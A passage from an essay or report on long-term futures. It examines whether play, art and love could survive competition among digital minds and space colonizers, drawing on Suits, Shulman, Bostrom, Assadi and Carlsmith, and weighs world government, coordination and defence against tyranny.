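Spurs are a difficult case for this view. Suppose a million copies of a rested em each spend an hour on the same interesting puzzle and then end. The puzzle is new and challenging to each copy, so none of them is bored. But the million hours are nearly identical, and if variety across a society matters, almost all of them add nothing. Yudkowsky's example of the endlessly repeated experience suggests he would count this as a loss, even though none of the workers would notice.

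His argument is less convincing when applied to play, humor, art and love separately. The Northern Aché had no dancing or lullabies, and some people take almost no pleasure in music, but few would call their lives worthless. Their lives have included many other good things, including novelty and challenge, which are part of most other pleasures. Losing music could be serious, but a future without it could still be far better than one in which nothing new ever happened.

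A person who lacks something is also different from a society that can never have it again. Someone who doesn't enjoy music may have children who do. But if competition removed the enjoyment of music from every mind, and kept removing it wherever it reappeared, nobody could recover it.

### Could the work itself be a game?

Perhaps ems could find what they needed in their work. The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined games in a way that helps to test this. In his definition, playing a game requires four things, which golf illustrates:

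1. The player tries to achieve a particular result, such as getting a ball into a hole.
2. The player uses only the means that the rules allow.
3. The rules forbid a more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole by hand.
4. The player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible.

Competition works against the third condition. An em that did its employer's accounts in Roman numerals for fun would be playing a game, but it would soon lose its job to an em that used a faster method. Work done by the best available method is not a game in Suits's sense, even if it is absorbing. A surgeon may enjoy a difficult operation as much as a climber enjoys a difficult route, but the surgeon would choose an easier method if there were one.

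Work can be eudaimonic without being a game. If a surgeon would happily operate without pay, and values doing so as part of a good life, surgery meets this report's definition of a eudaimonic activity. An em that loved its job in this way could spend all its time on productive work and still have a life worth living. It would be both a eudaimonic agent and a fitness-maximizer, so competition would not select against it.

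But competition would not protect what makes the work worth loving. If a new method turned the operation into ten hours of checking numbers, competition would favor it. The employer might then adjust the surgeon to love checking numbers. The surgeon would be as enthusiastic as before, but the job would have lost much of the skill, variety and human contact that made surgery seem worthwhile. People who think only the enthusiasm matters would not consider this a loss.

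Suits imagined the opposite change. In his utopia, machines meet every need, and someone who likes carpentry builds a house by hand although he could have one by wishing for it. Carpentry that used to be work has become a game. Suits thought game-playing would be the main occupation of people who no longer had to work. Competition would turn such games back into work only if the hand-built house sold for enough to pay for the extra hours.

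Play might also survive because it made ems better workers, and it would still be play. Natural selection presumably kept play in young animals because it was useful, but a kitten chasing a leaf is still playing, since it knows nothing about the benefit. Suits likewise accepted that professional athletes play games, even though they have further reasons for playing, such as money. Whether ems were playing would depend on why they accepted the rules, not on why their employers let them play.

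How long they could play would still depend on what benefited the employer. Suppose the first ten minutes of a soccer match made a team 3 percent more productive over a 12-hour day, and the rest of the match added nothing. Ten minutes is 1.4 percent of the day, so the employer would gain by allowing that much play. The employer would then stop the match, even if the players were enjoying it as much as anyone has ever enjoyed soccer.

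## How costly activities could persist without being useful

If only the first ten minutes of a soccer match make a team more productive, the other eighty have no competitive value. The full match would survive only if something protected the players from rivals who stopped after ten minutes. The players might also protect themselves by postponing the match until their rivals could no longer threaten them.

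### Compete first, play later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman imagined two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing an otherwise empty universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, because they could also spread at nearly top speed and start creating happy lives once there was no territory left to claim.

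Shulman's argument relies on a goal adding very little mass to a spacecraft. The fastest colonizers would probably be self-replicating probes, machines that travel to a star, build copies of themselves there and send the copies onward. Each probe would carry an AI system, star maps and technical plans, perhaps many exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of data. Instructions to create good lives later might add a billionth to the data, and the engines, fuel and factories would weigh far more than the data. Shulman therefore guessed that the instructions might slow a probe by only a trillionth. While the Locusts traveled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light-years behind, a distance light covers in less than four days. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter more than this gap.

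This handicap is tiny compared with the 5 percent of effort that play took in the two-type calculation, but in an infinite universe it would still be decisive. After a trillion trillion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded them and taken almost everything. In our universe the race ends, because space is expanding and distant galaxies recede too fast for any probe to reach. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable.

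The goal also has to stay the same as probes build more probes. Animals pass on new mutations in every generation, but a probe can compare several copies of its instructions and correct any errors before it builds the next probe. Shulman thought this would make significant changes many orders of magnitude rarer than in living things.

Some Eudaimonians could stop competing long before the race ended. Once a star is far behind the frontier, its inhabitants can do little to help the leading probes, so they lose little by using the star's energy to enjoy themselves.

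### Patience, changed goals and attackers

Robin Hanson replied that the plan could work for colonizers who controlled a large part of the early frontier, but that it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. But somebody still has to choose to program it. Assadi is unsure whether people would give up consumption now for benefits so far in the future.

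Another critic thought it would be easier to launch probes that only reproduced, since the people who paid for the launch would gain nothing personally from happiness in distant galaxies. Shulman replied that the first launches would take a huge effort, and that few people would support a plan to fill the universe with replicators.

Error correction preserves the wording of a goal, but later minds may interpret it differently or ignore it. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi points out that plenty of Bibles still exist but it is unclear whether anyone is carrying out their values. Bostrom also warns that minds can change as they learn, add new abilities or combine with other minds. He suggests a "safety pact", in which an agent gives a trusted overseer, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to undo changes the agent would not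 have approved beforehand. But an overseer that never changed might struggle to judge a much more capable mind.

The Eudaimonians would also have to defend what they had claimed. If defense were difficult, they might have to spend everything on weapons to survive. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help them. In an emergency, they could also use their resources quickly instead of saving them for a colder future, when the same energy would run more computation.

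The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a different problem in his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?* Shulman's argument is an example of what Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values can copy whatever their rivals do and differ only in how they eventually use the resources. But locust-like agents might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for anything else, good or bad, would find that absurd.

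Extra speed could matter far more than the weight of the instructions. If the Locusts traveled at 99.9 percent of the speed of light and the Eudaimonians at 99 percent, the Locusts would be about 90 million light-years ahead after 10 billion years, ignoring the expansion of space. Shulman expected the Eudaimonians to burn fuel too, as long as the extra speed gained them more resources than it used up. The Locusts would gain an advantage only by burning more fuel than that.

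That advantage may be small, because reaching high speeds takes little energy compared with a star's output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that accelerating 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light would take at least as much energy as the Sun gives off in a fraction of a minute. Reaching 99.9 percent would take about three and a half times as much. Real probes would need more than this minimum, and would also have to slow down on arrival. But if the true figure is anywhere near that minimum, the Eudaimonians could match the Locusts' speed and keep nearly all their resources.

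Even if the plan works, only a set of instructions survives the race. Nobody at the frontier needs to sing or joke in the meantime, and if the instructions fail, there may be nobody left who remembers why singing mattered. Competition could also return within each star system once its inhabitants began copying themselves. Emulations that competed indefinitely for the same hardware would have no end of the race to wait for.

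### Taxing work to pay for play

Where competition has no end, competitors could agree to change its rules. Bostrom first considers preventing fitness-maximizers from arising, but thinks this would fail. Some people are already willing to give up leisure to multiply, and others could become like them through ordinary growth and learning. Stopping this might require a static society in which nobody could experiment or reorganize anything.

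Nick Bostrom proposes changing which agents multiply fastest by taxing efficient but joyless ways of working and subsidizing eudaimonic agents. He prefers this to a ban because a ban would be wasteful, while a tax would still let fitness-maximizers do the jobs where they were most useful.

Suppose pure workers each have 100 units to spend on copying themselves, and eudaimonic agents each have 95. If the two types are equally common, taxing each pure worker 2.5 units and giving the proceeds to the eudaimonic agents leaves everyone with 97.5, so neither type outgrows the other. If only one agent in a hundred is eudaimonic, a tax of 0.05 units is enough, because there are so few agents to support. But the government would have to tell the two types apart, because a pure worker that could pass as eudaimonic would collect the subsidy and outgrow everyone else.

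It may seem odd to subsidize something people already value. Governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will spend more on enjoying themselves now. Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might nevertheless provide too little:

- Powerful fitness-maximizers might rob eudaimonic agents or influence governments to pass laws against their interests. They might also be the first to claim resources that nobody yet owns, such as other star systems.
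- Eudaimonic agents might lose their tastes or have descendants who don't share them. Unless at least as many agents changed in the other direction, the eudaimonic population would shrink.
- The survival of eudaimonic agents may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they help pay for it.

The market undersupplies public goods because each person has a reason not to contribute. Suppose a million people would each pay up to 10 units to ensure that art and friendship still exist in a thousand years, and a fund of a million units would achieve this. If everyone paid 1 unit, each would be 9 units better off. But one person's unit makes almost no difference to the fund, so each is tempted to keep it, and if they all do, the fund is never created.

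### Why one country could not do it alone

Such a tax would stop competition between individuals in a country, but the country would still have to compete with its neighbors. In the example with equal numbers, everyone in the country has 97.5 units to spend on copies, while everyone in a neighboring country made up entirely of pure workers has 100. If 100 units are enough to double a population in each period, the first country's population would halve relative to its neighbor's about every 40 periods.

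Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control this process. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside rivals to outgrow it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and included its own enforcement. It could leave people free to experiment and step in only when something threatened its basic laws.

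Enforcing laws across a galaxy would be difficult, since an order could take tens of thousands of years to arrive. Bostrom suggests that the singleton could give all its colonizers a basic desire to obey its laws and require them to check that their descendants shared it. It could postpone colonizing space until it could do this reliably.

He also considers what would happen if a general war over resources broke out before anyone set up a singleton. Each side might include both eudaimonic agents and fitness-maximizers. If agents could prove that they were permanently committed to an alliance, rival coalitions would bargain for the support of anyone still uncommitted. Some eudaimonic agents would join the winning side, and their allies could not turn on them afterward.

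This would protect agents who were slightly less efficient, because an ally who is 95 percent as productive as a pure worker is still worth having in a close contest. But they would have to make the deal early, because once they made up only a thousandth of the population, their support would hardly affect who won. The war could also do great damage and perhaps kill everyone. Bostrom points out that the winning alliance would be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one directly.

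### Assadi's three safeguards

Assadi's theory includes some ways to escape competition that do not require a single authority. He defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, though such a future need not be bad. He argues that any of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, and that it is hard to see what else would.

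A world government is one thing that could let costly activities persist without being useful. The largest political units have tended to grow over history, from bands of foragers to superpowers, but no state has ruled the whole world. Even a million years of world government would be a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

Costly activities could also persist through strong multilateral coordination, in which many parties limit competition without a government over them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licenses and divided their waters into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the system themselves. On a global scale, countries have limited the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

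Future technology might make such agreements easier. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots ("treaty bots") that enforce it automatically. But rivals who build a machine together may try to rig it. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary nuclear disarmament treaty. Contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest but accepted fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for destroying weapons it had kept. An object with very little nuclear material in it could fool the winning program.

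The last condition is a strong defensive advantage. For a long time, the farmers who displaced foragers elsewhere couldn't reach remote islands, and some people on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean still live by foraging. Shulman's patient colonizers rely on similar protection, because they stop competing only once they are safe.

Assadi turns these conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

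P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

The following numbers are purely illustrative:

| Condition that fails to appear | Probability |
|---|---|
| World government | 60% |
| Strong coordination, given no world government | 60% |
| Strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others | 50% |
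| All three | 18% |

In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi put his own lower bound at about 10 percent. Someone who thought the three conditions equally likely would need to be almost 80 percent confident of each to get that bound below 1 percent.

The result is a lower bound because a safeguard may exist and still fail. A world government might be too weak to limit competition, or competition might break out among the officials who run it. But the calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of AI. If there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't, the illustrative 18 percent would fall to about 14 percent.

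The bound is also not the probability that play, humor, art and love will disappear, because they could survive in an evolutionary future if they were useful enough, and a world government could abolish them deliberately.

### Would defense be easier in space?

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers it plausible that a group holding a star system could defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to hit precise targets from light-years away, and the defenders could threaten to destroy whatever it hoped to capture. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a cloud of dust around the system would almost certainly destroy anything arriving near the speed of light.

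But attackers in space would have advantages too. Even a small projectile can do enormous damage to a planet if it is fast enough, and it can come from any direction. If the victims couldn't tell who had fired it, they couldn't credibly threaten to retaliate. In his interview on Hear This Idea, Assadi had no firm view on which side would win. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought there was perhaps an 80 percent chance that defense would mostly have the advantage, and so expected uncontrolled Locusts to reduce the value of the future by about 20 percent.

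If defense beats attack, costly activities could last without any central authority. Eudaimonic agents that held 30 percent of the star systems when expansion ended could keep that share indefinitely, even if they used it inefficiently, such as by spending centuries on carnivals. But good defenses would not help them acquire that share. Even if nobody fought, the agents most eager to claim new stars might claim most of them.

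The peace would also hold only between systems, so each system would still need a way to stop its own inhabitants from competing until nobody had time for carnivals.

### Institutions that AI could make permanent

Past institutions have not lasted long enough to determine the far future. Rulers die, officials lose interest and new generations want something else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, could remove some of these causes of change.

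A government could store an exact copy of an AI system loyal to its constitution and keep replacing its officials with fresh copies. If a copy began to interpret the law differently, the government could compare it with the original. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that such a system could maintain itself indefinitely. According to the paper, some institutions or values are reasonably likely to become effectively permanent this century, and this is at least as likely as human extinction.

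This makes Bostrom's singleton easier to imagine than it was in 2004. A constitution that reserved a tenth of all computing power for music, games and friendship might survive for millions of years, even if those activities never produced anything. But AI officials could preserve a ban on them just as faithfully.

Rapid progress could also make competition harsher before anyone had agreed on a constitution. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI researchers could produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, while human institutions would still take months or years to make decisions. Countries that ignored safety, or gave digital workers no legal protection, might grow faster than others. The others might then drop their own protections to keep up, including any guarantee of time off for digital workers.

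AI might help countries reach agreements in time. Two governments could each send an AI negotiator with access to its side's secrets. The negotiators could work out a deal, report only its terms and delete everything else. But if a treaty bot then enforced the deal forever, both governments might come to regret it and be unable to change it.

How much any of this would help depends partly on what the competitors want. Carlsmith distinguishes races that everyone would like to slow down from competition with agents who want to race. In an arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so an agreement they can trust benefits both. Two groups of emulations that wanted more free time could make a similar deal. Locusts, which want only to spread as fast as possible, have no reason to accept one. Stopping them could require force, and Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require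 constraining them, despite the risks.

### Tyranny and stagnation

A power strong enough to stop every competitor would also be hard to remove. Bostrom warns that creating such a power, which he calls a singleton, could increase the risk of a permanent and oppressive global regime. He leaves open which policies would make sense now.

Assadi quotes Bryan Caplan's argument that such a regime could be much more stable than past dictatorships. Unlike Soviet leaders, its leaders would have no freer or richer country to compare their own with, and they could let the economy stagnate without falling behind a rival. Stagnation might even help them stay in power, because following the rule "Avoid all change" is simpler than working out which changes are dangerous. Under that rule, people might keep the old songs but need permission to write new ones.

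A milder danger is that a world government would gradually get worse at its job. Hanson argues that organizations, legal systems and software tend to decay with age. Competition normally replaces the worst of them, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it.

A remedy can also do more harm than it prevents. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but its control over citizens would make the future 5 percent less valuable. If the best available future is worth 100, the future is worth 99 on average without the government and 95 with it.

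If the government instead prevents a 10 percent chance of a worthless evolutionary future, having the government is better, because the average is 95 with it and 90 without it. But if half of what people value would survive competition, the average is 95 either way, and even a small chance of tyranny would make having the government worse. The case for such a drastic remedy therefore depends on how much play, humor, art and love would survive without it.

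In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi was more optimistic about promoting multilateral coordination than creating a world government, partly because coordination would also reduce other risks, such as war. He suggested, among other things, a lie detector reliable enough to show whether a leader means to keep a treaty. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that authoritarian governments could use the same technology to identify dissenters.
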